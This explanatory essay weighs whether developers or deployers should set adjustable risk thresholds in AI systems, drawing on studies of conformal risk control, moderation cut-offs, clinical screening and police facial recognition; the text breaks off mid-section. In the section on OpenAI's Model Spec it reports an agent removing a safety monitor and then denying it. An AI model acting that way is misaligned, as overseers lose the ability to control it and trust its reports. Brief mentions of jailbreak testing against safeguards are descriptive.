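# Who should set the risk level of an adjustable AI system

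## What an adjustable risk setting is and how it works

A risk setting is a value that someone can change after an AI system is trained. It determines how much risk of harm the system allows in exchange for usefulness. An email filter, for example, scores each message by how much it resembles fraud and moves those above a threshold to the junk folder. Lowering this threshold keeps more fraud out of the inbox but also sends more genuine messages from the bank to junk. Changing the threshold doesn't change the model that scores the messages.

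Content filters, medical software, driverless cars and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks such as sending email or editing files) can all have such settings. Someone who did not build the model can change one in seconds. Five parties have a stake in who does so. The developer is the organisation that builds the model and decides which settings exist. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to work, such as a hospital, a police force or a software company. The user gives the system its tasks, or rides in it. The regulator is a public body with legal power to set conditions on the others. A third party, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of a driverless car, bears some of the system's risk but neither chose nor operates it. These roles can overlap. For example, a company that runs its own chatbot is both developer and deployer.

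### Three kinds of setting

The email filter's setting is a cut-off on a risk score. Most of the evidence below concerns cut-offs like this one, because they are the easiest settings to measure.

Another kind of setting is a rule for when to act, ask or decline. A banking assistant might pay any invoice under £50 from a known supplier, ask the customer about larger ones, and decline to pay accounts on a fraud list. Raising the limit from £50 to £500 would be a relaxation, meaning a change of setting that accepts more risk. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) presents a guard model for software agents in which changing one threshold moves the line between acting and asking while refusals stay fixed.

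Rules like these need to state what their percentage limit is a percentage of. Suppose a hospital's software drafts reports on 1,000 X-rays, releases 100 without review and leaves the other 900 to radiologists, and ten of the released reports are badly wrong. Those ten are 1% of all X-rays but 10% of released reports, so they meet a 2% limit on the first measure and exceed it on the second. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, give methods for controlling either percentage. They recommend controlling the percentage of all cases when total harm must stay under a fixed limit, and the percentage of released cases when only low-risk cases should be released.

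The remaining kind is a risk attitude built into the system's choices, meaning how strongly it prefers a safer option to a riskier one with a better average result. Investment apps offer this as "cautious" or "adventurous". Suppose one fund returns 3% every year and another gains 20% or loses 10% with equal chance, for an average of 5%. An app might value each fund at its average return minus k times its spread, where the spread is 0 for the steady fund and 15 points for the other. Changing k changes how much weight the app gives to bad outcomes, but not its forecasts. With k at zero the app buys the volatile fund, and once k passes 2/15, or about 0.13, it buys the steady one.

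A related method adjusts a system's whole pattern of behaviour. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) combine two policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. One is cautious and has a safe record, while the other is expected to perform better but is untested in use. A number β limits how much more likely the combined system can be to take an action than the cautious policy would be. The system behaves almost exactly like the cautious policy when β is very small, and like the untested one when β is large. The user chooses a tolerable rate of violations, and the method uses data recorded under the cautious policy to set β accordingly. Changing the tolerable rate does not require retraining either policy.

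Prinster and colleagues note that older methods make people set a parameter like β directly and learn by trial and error what risk it brings. Their own method separates choosing the risk from setting β, so a hospital board or a regulator can choose a tolerable rate of harm without knowing what β is, and leave engineers to work out β from that rate.

### One model, many risk levels

A single model can serve many risk levels if it produces a score that is compared with an adjustable cut-off. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) built a content moderation model that works this way. It reads a prompt to a chatbot, or the chatbot's reply, and gives it a severity score from 0 to 100. A platform then blocks everything at or above its cut-off, which is 20 for strict moderation, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. A prompt that scores 45 is blocked under the strict and moderate settings but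 allowed under the loose one. Ding and colleagues suggest a cut-off of 40 for platforms that don't specify a level of strictness.

Changing the risk level changes what counts as an error. Ding and colleagues' test set has 2,000 prompts: 1,000 benign ones and 250 in each of four tiers, from low to extreme severity. Under the strict definition, all 1,000 prompts in the four tiers are unsafe. The moderate definition allows the low tier, which leaves 750 unsafe prompts, and the loose definition leaves 500. Ding and colleagues call such definitions "inherently normative" and offer their own as tools for testing, not as universal standards.

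Not every model supports an adjustable risk setting. Qwen3Guard, a moderation model that sorts content into safe and unsafe, had an F1 score of 83.0 on the strict version of the prompt test and 67.1 on the loose version, even after the researchers chose a new cut-off for each. (F1 runs to 100 and penalises both missed harms and false alarms.) FlexGuard, with cut-offs tuned in the same way, scored 84.0 and 78.3. A cut-off works well only if the model ranks content accurately by severity, and a model trained on yes-or-no labels may rank mild and grave violations poorly against each other.

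Moving the cut-off trades missed harms against needless refusals, and the rate of exchange changes along the way. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested several models that return a score between 0 and 1 instead of text. One of them, a commercial model called Jev, scored 850 prompts from a public collection named WildGuardMix, of which 377 were harmful and 473 harmless. Their published percentages imply these counts at five cut-offs:

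| Cut-off | Harmless prompts let through | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts let through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very cautious | 178 | 295 | 0 |
| Cautious | 368 | 105 | 17 |
| Middling | 442 | 31 | 52 |
| Bold | 458 | 15 | 67 |
| Very bold | 464 | 9 | 90 |

These points form a line that starts almost flat and ends steep when harmless prompts served are plotted on the horizontal axis and harmful prompts admitted on the vertical axis. Going from very cautious to cautious serves 190 more harmless prompts and admits 17 more harmful ones, a ratio of about eleven to one. The next step serves 74 more harmless prompts and admits 35 more harmful ones. The step to bold adds 16 harmless prompts and 15 harmful ones, and the last step adds 6 harmless prompts and 23 harmful ones.

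The choice of cut-off depends on how bad a harm the system allows is compared with a needless refusal. Of these five points, someone who thinks the harm is ten times as bad would choose the cautious cut-off, while someone who thinks the two are equally bad would choose the bold one. A better model would lower the whole line, with fewer harms at each level of service, but somebody would still have to pick a point on it. The parties are also likely to weigh the two errors differently, since a refusal affects the user and an allowed harm often affects a third party.

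### From a chosen risk to a setting

Suppose the deciding party has named a risk, for instance that no more than 2% of cases should end in a missed harm. Engineers still have to find the cut-off that delivers it. One widely used method is conformal risk control. Collect n test cases with known answers and run the system on them at each candidate setting λ, where a higher λ means more caution. Then choose the least cautious λ for which

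(n/(n+1))·R(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α

Here R(λ) is the average loss on the n test cases, B is the largest loss a single case can cause, and α is the chosen risk. The term B/(n+1) is a safety margin. It has the same effect as assuming that the next, unseen case will have loss B and averaging it in with the rest.

Suppose there are 999 test cases, the loss is 1 for each missed harm and 0 otherwise (so B = 1), and α = 0.02. If a setting misses k harms, R is k/999 and the left-hand side is (k + 1)/1,000, which is at most 0.02 when k is at most 19. If the only candidate cut-offs are 60, 50 and 45, and they miss 34, 22 and 19 harms respectively, the rule selects 45.

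The margin has almost no effect with this many cases, but it matters when there are few. At 100 test cases, the rule allows one error where a plain 2% limit would allow two. At 48, it rejects every setting, even one with no errors, because 1/49 is already more than 2%. A deployer who wants a very low α therefore needs many labelled cases. A risk of one in a million requires at least 999,999.

The rule works only if more caution never increases the loss. This holds when the loss counts missed harms over all cases, but it can fail when the loss is the share of accepted prompts that are harmful, because a stricter cut-off also removes harmless prompts, which can raise that share. Prinster and colleagues extend the method to such losses by searching from the cautious end and accepting a setting only if it and every more cautious setting meet the limit. Their proof needs some further conditions,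 mainly that replacing one test case would not change the result much.

In the standard version, the guarantee of "at most 2%" holds on average over all the test samples someone might have drawn, but not necessarily for the particular sample they did draw (*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, 2026). In the simplest case, with right-or-wrong outcomes and no tied scores, the true error rate in the example above would vary around 2% with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, and a little under half of all samples would lead to a setting with a true error rate somewhat above 2%. Stricter versions of the method keep the true rate within α for, say, 90% of samples, but they produce more cautious settings.

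### Why good calibration is not enough

A model's scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that one in ten of the prompts scored 0.10 is harmful, and likewise for other scores. If the scores were perfectly calibrated, anyone who wanted at most 10% of accepted prompts to be harmful could set the cut-off at 0.10 without testing it. Each accepted prompt would have a risk below 10%, so the accepted prompts as a group would too.

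Messoudi and Mansar tested this shortcut in October 2026 on 47 pairings of model and dataset, at six risk budgets between 5% and 50%. It exceeded the budget in 105 of the 250 settings where they could measure the outcome, or 42%. In the worst case, it exceeded a 5% budget by 73 percentage points. They also tried choosing the most useful cut-off that had met the budget on a calibration sample, with no margin for sampling error. That exceeded the budget slightly more than half the time, though usually by only one or two percentage points. Learn Then Test was the most reliable of the three methods. It approves a cut-off only when the sample gives strong statistical evidence that the true risk is within budget, and it exceeded the budget in 12 of 153 settings, or 7.8%.

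The drawback of that reliability was that the test approved no cut-off in 129 of the 282 settings, so the system had to fall back on its conservative action throughout, such as blocking every prompt. At a 5% budget, the test approved a cut-off for only 10 of the 47 pairings.

The shortcut fails because the usual calibration figure averages the gap between score and frequency over all inputs, but the risk depends only on the inputs below the cut-off. On WildGuardMix, Qwen3Guard's scores were off by 0.085 on average, but 9.2% of the prompts accepted at a cut-off of 0.05 were harmful. Calibration also doesn't carry over from one task to another. Jev's average gap was 0.034 on WildGuardMix and 0.29 when sorting relevant from irrelevant scientific papers.

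The shortcut can also err towards too much caution. With a 15% budget on WildGuardMix, Jev accepted 68.7% of harmless prompts using the shortcut, compared with 96.8% using the tested cut-off, which still stayed within budget. Whoever chooses the risk level, someone has to check the cut-off against labelled cases from the job at hand.

### A risk level that fixes the size of a clinical model

A risk setting can control things other than refusals. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (Lazem and Teahan, October 2026) uses one to decide how far a hospital can compress a language model. Compression here means storing the model's numbers less precisely, typically in 4 bits instead of 16, so that it fits on cheaper hardware. The compressed model answers when the gap between its scores for "accept" and "reject" is wide enough. Otherwise, the case goes to the full model. The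 chosen risk is the highest rate at which the compressed model's answers may differ from those the full model would have given.

The experiment covered eleven models and 2,500 decisions about whether an item extracted from a patient's notes was correct, with half the decisions used for calibration and half for testing. At a chosen risk of 1%, the average cost of running the models, including the cases passed upwards, was 31.2% to 62.8% of the full model's. At 5% risk it was 25.0% to 38.4%, and at 10% it was 25.0% to 30.2%, with eight of the eleven models at the 25% floor that 4-bit storage allows. For the largest models, compression cut memory use from more than 140 gigabytes to about 42, so they needed one large accelerator chip instead of two. Relaxing the setting therefore saves money for whoever pays for the hardware, which gives that party a financial reason to accept more risk if it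 also chooses the setting.

"Risk" in this study means disagreement with the full model, not clinical error. Where the full model is wrong, a compressed model that agrees with it is wrong too. Lazem and Teahan acknowledge this and propose that clinicians next grade the disagreements by severity.

### What a guarantee of this kind leaves open

All these methods control an average, so the error rate can still be much higher for some kinds of cases. In the compression study, with a single threshold set for 5% disagreement, the compressed version of OpenBioLLM-70B disagreed with the full version on 17.4% of the cases it rejected. Using separate thresholds for "accept" and "reject" fixed this, mostly with a small loss of efficiency, though for three models the compressed version could no longer handle any rejections.

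Another example is software that checks the surgeon's view during keyhole gallbladder surgery. Before clipping anything, the surgeon should expose the anatomy clearly enough to rule out cutting the bile duct by mistake. The software analyses the video and either confirms the view or prompts the surgeon to look again. In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) calibrated such software to wrongly confirm 10% of inadequate views on average, then ran it on 300 test videos that panels of three experts had rated. In 39 of these videos, one expert had judged the view adequate and the other two had not. The software wrongly confirmed 8 of the 39, or 21%. A stricter cut-off, meant to keep to the 10% limit for disputed videos as well, reduced this to 2, but it also reduced the share of adequate views that the software confirmed in time from 35% to 10%.

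Thirty-nine videos is a small sample, but Xiang and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised model of expert panels, a more accurate recogniser confirms at least as many disputed cases as a less accurate one at a fixed average error rate. If that also holds in practice, waiting for better models will not solve the problem.

The guarantees also hold only for cases like those tested. Lazem and Teahan balanced their sample between items to accept and items to reject, and found that their single threshold could exceed its target when the mix changed. The problem is worse for a content filter, because people who want to get past it will change what they write.

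The risk setting accounts for severity only if the loss measures it. A loss that counts every miss as 1 gives a missed insult the same weight as a missed recipe for nerve gas. Weighting the losses fixes this, for instance with 1 for a mild miss and 100 for a grave one, but it raises B, the maximum loss, to 100, so more test cases are needed. With 999 cases, B/(n+1) is 0.1, and no setting can satisfy an α of 0.02. A setting can pass only with at least 4,999 cases, and at that minimum it must have no misses. Someone also has to choose the weights, which means judging how bad each harm is.

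The mathematics does not determine which α is right. Messoudi and Mansar ran budgets from 5% to 50%, and Lazem and Teahan from 1% to 10%, to show the consequences of different choices, but they left the choice itself to others. British safety law approaches that choice through its ALARP rule, which requires a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". People's attitudes to risk also differ, which is one argument for letting users choose. Even people who accept the same guarantee may disagree about how to act on it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) considers people who receive a list of possible answers with a promise about how often the list contains the true one. For someone who cares only about the average result, the paper finds no single best way to use such a list. It suggests that planning for the worst answer on the list may be reasonable in medical diagnosis.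 Lazem and Teahan add that whoever chooses α should fix it before seeing the test results, because the guarantee does not cover a level picked afterwards to suit them.

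## The case for developers setting the level

The developer already makes part of the choice, because it decides which settings exist and how well the model supports them. The first argument for letting the developer also choose the level, or at least set limits on it, is that it has practical advantages no other party has.

One reason for developers to set the level is testing. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model good enough at finding software flaws to help with serious cyberattacks. Anthropic therefore runs classifiers alongside it, which are separate AI systems that look for misuse and stop the main model from answering. Anthropic says outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours attacking these safeguards in a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people for finding flaws) and found no universal jailbreak, a technique that broadly defeats the safeguards. However, the UK AI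 Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief trial. A hospital that buys access to such a model could not repeat this work, and it would be wasteful for every buyer to try.

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also change the setting for every customer at once, and it can see activity across customers that no single customer can see. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread across many requests. A developer loses these advantages if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the safeguards.

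Finally, only the developer can withhold a model from everyone. A cautious deployer can decline to use a dangerous model but can't stop a reckless deployer from using it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It held back general release of a model of that class until June, when it judged its new safeguards strong enough.

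### Shared responsibility

There is also a moral case for developers setting the level, made in the second of three papers on the risk attitudes of AI agents in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024). An OpenAI grant funded the work, which is a possible source of bias because the conclusion favours developer control, although parts of the paper are uncomfortable reading for developers.

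The paper lists seven arrangements, from least developer control to most:

1. The system copies the user's risk attitude.
2. It copies the user's attitude unless that attitude is unreasonable ("deference with guardrails").
3. It starts from the developer's default and moves part of the way towards the user.
4. It takes the attitude common in the user's demographic group.
5. The developer offers a menu of fixed attitudes and the user picks one.
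6. The developer fixes the attitude but varies it by context, so that a financial agent is more cautious than one that books restaurants.
7. The developer fixes one attitude for every user and context.

"Developers should set the level" can therefore mean anything from a ban on extreme settings to a single value for everyone.

The argument for some developer control begins with the worry that autonomous agents create responsibility gaps. If an agent causes harm, perhaps nobody is to blame, since neither the developer nor the user controlled what it did and the agent can't sensibly be blamed. Clatterbuck and colleagues respond with an example from the philosopher Sven Nyholm. An adult and a child rob a bank, and the child carries the gun while the adult supervises, ready to step in. Most of the blame goes to the adult, who understands what the robbery means and could have stopped it. Like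 the child, today's AI systems lack that understanding, so accountability falls on the people who design and supervise them.

Who is responsible when an autonomous system causes harm depends on how the work of running it is divided. In a 2016 crash, a Tesla in autonomous mode hit a truck that its sensors had missed. Clatterbuck and colleagues think it could make sense to hold the driver accountable if the company had told the driver to supervise. In another crash that year, a Google car hit a bus after wrongly predicting that the bus would yield. They say the person in the car had neither the job nor the means of supervising it, while Google's engineers monitored and updated it. They conclude that Google was at least partly responsible, which Google accepted.

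An agent's risk attitude partly determines what it does, so a developer that shares responsibility for the agent's actions has reason to constrain that attitude. This is a good argument for guardrails, which the paper recommends. It doesn't justify a single fixed level, because by the same reasoning users who supervise an agent share the responsibility and have a claim to some of the control.

### Duties of care to users and to everyone else

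Clatterbuck and colleagues also appeal to the duty of care. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the 1932 case behind the modern law of negligence, the court held that people must take reasonable care not to injure those whom their acts will foreseeably affect. A driver who never has the brakes checked is negligent, and one who knows they are bad and drives anyway is reckless. A developer avoids negligence by testing how its agents behave under different risk attitudes, and it should publish the results. For a range of travel assistants, these might be the percentage of flights missed and the average time spent in airports. American pension plans already have to show savers the past returns of each fund they offer.

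Users who choose from such a menu after seeing the record take on some responsibility for the result. But Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that this justifies offering every option. They imagine a financial assistant so risk-seeking that it puts all of a client's money into lottery tickets, and ask whether a responsible developer could offer it. They give no general threshold for recklessness because it depends on the stakes and the setting.

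The duty of care is a weaker argument for letting developers set the level than it seems, because what it requires depends on what counts as harming a user. If harm means losing money or getting hurt, the duty favours caution. If an agent also harms users by taking risks on a basis they reject, the duty requires the developer to match each user's attitude to risk as closely as it can.

I think no argument for developer limits is stronger than the need to protect third parties. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a passenger who hates being late and whose driverless car calculates that driving 30 miles an hour over the speed limit gives the best chance of arriving on time. Driving at that speed would match the passenger's wishes perfectly, but the people on the pavement have not agreed to the risk. One objection in the paper is that if a few companies set the risk attitudes of agents that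 act for millions of people, they take over decisions that those people used to make separately, and voters have little control over those companies.

### Whether the default should be cautious

A developer that doesn't know its users' risk attitudes will get some of them wrong. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that when we choose for someone whose attitude is unknown, we should assume the most risk-avoiding attitude within reason. In her example, a carpool driver finds that the rear seatbelts are broken. The driver may fix them and arrive late without asking anyone, even if all the passengers would have preferred to go, but needs everyone's permission to drive without working seatbelts.

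Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this counts the harm of a loss but ignores the harm of a missed gain. The two funds described earlier show how large a missed gain can be. Over 20 years, £10,000 grows to about £18,100 in the steady fund and, with ten good years and ten bad ones, to about £21,600 in the volatile fund. But the volatile fund has a 41% chance of finishing behind the steady one, and a 13% chance of finishing below the original £10,000. A saver whose app quietly chose the steady fund has grounds for complaint, and so does a saver who lost money in the volatile one. Ranking the second complaint far above the first is already risk-averse, so the default expresses the developer's own attitude to risk.

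The seatbelt example is persuasive because caution may prevent a death and causes only a late start. A cautious default is easy to defend when the possible loss is that much greater than the inconvenience, or when the loss would fall on a third party. It is much harder to defend when the user's own savings are at risk, and the developer then has less claim to decide.

### Fixed limits and adjustable defaults at OpenAI

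OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is close to deference with guardrails. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. (By "developers" OpenAI means those who build on its models, many of whom are deployers.)

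OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, explains the layers. Each rule has a level of authority, and the level determines who can override it:

| Layer | Who can change it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard rules | Only OpenAI | Refusing to help make a bomb |
| User-level defaults | Users and developers, by explicit instruction | Truthfulness and objectivity |
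| Guidelines | Users and developers, explicitly or by implication | Tone and style |

OpenAI reserves hard rules mostly for catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, law-breaking and attempts to undermine the ranking. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules in the October version are still defaults that others can change.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found the ranking essentially unchanged, except that OpenAI moved the principle "control and communicate side effects" from the hard rules to the user-level defaults, where users can explicitly override it. The principle includes avoiding irreversible actions and preferring steps that someone can undo. According to an AI model that Mowshowitz consulted, the change made no practical difference, given what users could already do, but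 he still regretted it. A related hard rule still requires the model to treat its side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already made this division, combining fixed rules with defaults that users or developers could override. The October change shows that the developer can move a behaviour from one layer to another whenever it revises the document.

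Writing down a limit also does not ensure that a model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Constantin notes that, a week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic varies the risk level by customer. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos "are the same underlying model". Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Mythos 5.2 lacks those safeguards. Only authorised organisations can use it, according to Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026). Organisations apply through separate verification programmes for the life sciences and cybersecurity. The previous release worked the same way. Anthropic's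 *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as "two configurations" of one model.

Anthropic explained the mechanism in most detail for version 5. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities in bulk, an older and weaker model answers instead, and the user is told. More than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. Anthropic lifts the safeguards separately for each type of hazard. It gave security partners the model without its cyber safeguards, and it planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for biology researchers while keeping the cyber ones.

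A defender and an attacker may ask the same question about the same software flaw, and a classifier that sees only the question must treat them alike, wherever its cut-off is set. Vetting users can reduce the share of requests that come from attackers. Suppose that one such request in 100 from the general public is malicious, but only one in 10,000 from vetted firms. Answering 10,000 requests from the public would then mean answering about 100 malicious ones, compared with about one for the vetted firms. The developer is well placed to vet users because it controls access to the model.

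Anthropic routed most of Fable 5's biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model and planned to admit only a small number of researchers to the scheme at first, which left everyone else with the weaker model for most of these requests. It conceded that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and would frustrate some users. This is some evidence that a commercial developer will not always choose the riskier setting. Anthropic also charges the same price per token for both versions of 5.2, so it earns no more per token when it lifts the safeguards, though each newly approved customer still brings in revenue.

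### How clearly developers state the risk they accept

An outsider can't tell from either company's arrangement how much risk it was willing to accept. The natural place to look is a company's safety framework, which describes how it will manage catastrophic risks. Twelve AI companies have published one since an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of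 the shortfall was avoidable.

Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues wanted a maximum acceptable risk, expressed as a probability and a severity, but mostly found words such as "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable conditions attached. An engineer can't calculate a cut-off from the word "acceptable", and two executives could read the same framework, choose very different settings and both claim to have followed it. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without a stated tolerance defines acceptable risk implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders can't easily see when that standard weakens.

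The study graded only documents, and a company's practice may be better or worse than its paperwork. The scoring involved judgement, and the benchmark came from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. The frameworks deal with catastrophes, so a company that is vague about how much risk from biological weapons it will tolerate might still have a precise target for its spam filter. The risk of rare disasters is also very hard to measure, but a company can say how much would be too much without first being able to measure it.

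### Whether a self-set limit holds under competition

Stelling and colleagues argue that a framework should commit the company to pausing development or deployment if it can't achieve the required safeguards. A unilateral commitment of this kind binds the company whatever its rivals do. Anthropic, which scored highest in the study, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. In November, The Next Web reported that critics were citing the decision against the company (*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*).

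The decision shows that a developer can withdraw a limit it set for itself, even a developer that outscored its peers. The decision alone does not prove that competition was the cause. A defender could say that a careful company that stops while others continue gives up its influence and makes nobody safer. That may well be true, but it means the risk a developer will accept depends on what its rivals are doing, which gives third parties little protection.

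In their frameworks, several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards weaken collectively. If each company may add a little risk to what the others already pose, the total can keep growing even though each addition looks small. Some companies had also weakened their commitments over time without clear justification, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause.

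### The conflict of interest

A developer profits when its system is useful, but much of the harm may fall on other people, so it has a motive to accept more risk than they would. Developers can reply that bad choices hurt them too, through lawsuits, lost reputation and the embarrassment of breaking published commitments. Clatterbuck and colleagues take the pressure from lawsuits and reputation seriously, and recommend that developers bind themselves further with third-party audits and protection for employees who speak up.

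Liability restrains a developer only if the developer is the one held liable. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in the United States. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that federal investigators said would probably have prevented the crash. The replacement system delayed hard braking by one second, partly to avoid false alarms. This delay was in effect a risk setting, and at 39 miles an hour the car would travel about 17 metres in that second. The car alerted its test driver 0.2 seconds before impact. Investigators named the driver's distraction by a phone as the probable cause, and also criticised Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Prosecutors charged only the driver, who later pleaded guilty to a lesser offence.

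Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that a company can set up a system so that a human supervisor takes the blame for harm they had no realistic chance of preventing. They add that a developer might reduce its legal exposure by deferring more to users. Liability could then push a developer to let users choose the setting when it should be limiting their choice.

Concern for reputation gives developers the strongest reason to prevent harm when the harm is visible and easy to trace. A chatbot that insults its users makes headlines, but a slightly higher rate of harm spread across millions of strangers may not. Needless refusals also damage a product's reputation, and customers notice them at once, so concern for reputation can favour a bolder setting as easily as a safer one. OpenAI lists maintaining its "license to operate" among the three goals behind its Model Spec, which suggests that it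 feels this pressure, but a company with that goal will mainly avoid the harms that threaten its licence.

Published commitments are the weakest of these restraints as long as they are vague and the company can rewrite them. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but the developer writes that framework and defines acceptable risk in it. Stelling and colleagues also found that seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit and that the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero.

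The developers' reply is therefore good enough to trust them with making settings stricter. A developer that removes a dangerous setting, or refuses to release one, usually gives up revenue, and it has the best information about what could go wrong. The reply is much less convincing when a developer relaxes a setting and third parties bear the added risk. To be trusted with relaxing settings, a developer would need at least to state how much risk it will tolerate as a number and let someone else check whether it has stayed within that limit.

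## The case for deployers setting the level

A developer can test a model more thoroughly than its customers can, but it can't know how serious each mistake will be for them. A clinic with idle scanners can handle more false alarms than one with a three-month queue. For a police force, missing a murderer is worse than missing a shoplifter. The deployer knows how many staff can check the alerts, how common the target is among the people it deals with, and what it will do with each result. These facts can change which threshold is best, even when the model stays the same.

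### How the costs of error move the threshold

Suppose a hospital's software gives each patient a probability p of having a disease. If a false alarm costs F and a missed case costs M, then sending the patient for a test has an expected error cost of (1 − p) × F, and not sending them has an expected cost of p × M. Testing is the cheaper choice when

p > F/(F + M)

If a miss is 5 times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should test everyone whose probability is above 1/6, or about 17%. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/51, or about 2%. The developer can supply the probabilities, but the hospital is better placed to judge how bad each error is.

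This formula needs well-calibrated scores, which are hard to get, so it is safer to work from measured error rates. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives such rates for software that British police use to identify people in photographs. The software compares a photo of an unknown person with a database of photos taken of people in police custody, and returns the faces whose similarity score passes a threshold. Using a database of about 180,000 photos, the laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who had another photo in it and 3,914 for people who did not.

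Here are its results, converted to counts per 1,000 searches of each kind. A false match means the software returned at least one face for someone who was not in the database, and it has a weight of 1.

| Threshold | Missed matches | False matches | Total cost if a miss costs 5 | Total cost if a miss costs 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 | 405 | 4,050 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 | 132 | 1,302 |
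| 0.80 | 10 | 27 | 77 | 527 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 | 156 | 381 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 | 336 | 426 |

The best of these thresholds is 0.80 if a miss is 5 times as bad as a false match, and 0.75 if it is 50 times as bad. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 avoids 5 misses but adds 104 false matches, so it only makes sense for someone who thinks a miss is at least 21 times as bad as a false match.

The best threshold also depends on how often the person searched for is in the database. The table assumes that this is true of half of all searches. If it is true of only one in ten, there are more opportunities for false matches and fewer for misses, and the best thresholds rise to 0.85 and 0.80. A developer that chose one threshold for all its customers would therefore choose badly for some of them.

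Some police forces already adjust thresholds to circumstances. PoliticsHome reported that Suffolk and Essex police chose a threshold of 0.55 for live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by for people on a watchlist. The forces said this followed testing by the University of Cambridge. (They use a different algorithm, so this number isn't comparable with those in the table.) Essex had recorded one false match and Suffolk none, though Suffolk had used the system only twice. Suffolk's policy lets the authorising officer lower the threshold if there is a case for it, for example when looking for suspects immediately after a terrorist attack. Missing a suspect could then lead to deaths, and the suspects are more likely than usual to be nearby, but a distant developer could not weigh this in time.

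### A threshold carried to another clinic

Another argument for local control is that the same threshold can produce very different results at a new site, as a study of breast screening found. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (2023), De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues ran a commercial AI tool on three years of past mammograms from a regional British screening programme, covering about 56,000 women. At the threshold specified in advance, the tool would have recalled 48% of the women for further checks, whereas the programme had recalled 5%. Recalibrating the threshold on local images lowered the tool's rate to 13%.

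The tool's recall rate also roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines, so the researchers set a separate threshold for each software version. With these thresholds, the tool would have recalled 91% of the women whose cancers the programme had found at screening and 34% of those whose cancers were diagnosed between screening rounds.

The upgrade changed the images but not the AI tool. A clinic knows when it upgrades its machines, but the tool's developer may not, so someone at the clinic has to check the threshold and be able to change it.

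But few clinics could do this alone. A clinic that screens 5,000 women a year may find only a few dozen cancers, too few to measure the miss rate precisely. Even the recalibrated tool would have recalled more than twice as many women as the programme did. A sensible arrangement is for the developer to supply the testing method and data pooled from many sites, and for the screening service to decide how many extra recalls it would accept to find one more cancer.

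The screening service has a financial interest in that decision. Recalls take up its staff and scanners, while a missed cancer harms the patient, so a service that is short of radiologists has a reason to raise the threshold. In screening, raising the threshold is the relaxation, because it accepts more missed cancers. For police looking for suspects, the relaxation is lowering the threshold, which puts strangers at risk by producing more false matches. A deployer is likely to lean toward the setting that reduces the errors that burden it. Clinicians at least owe a professional duty to the patient who would suffer from a miss, whereas the police have no such relationship with a stranger whom their software wrongly matches.

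### The threshold for Britain's police photo database

British police search for faces in the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody images. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces make around 25,000 of these searches a month. The images they search with usually come from sources such as CCTV, phones and doorbell cameras.

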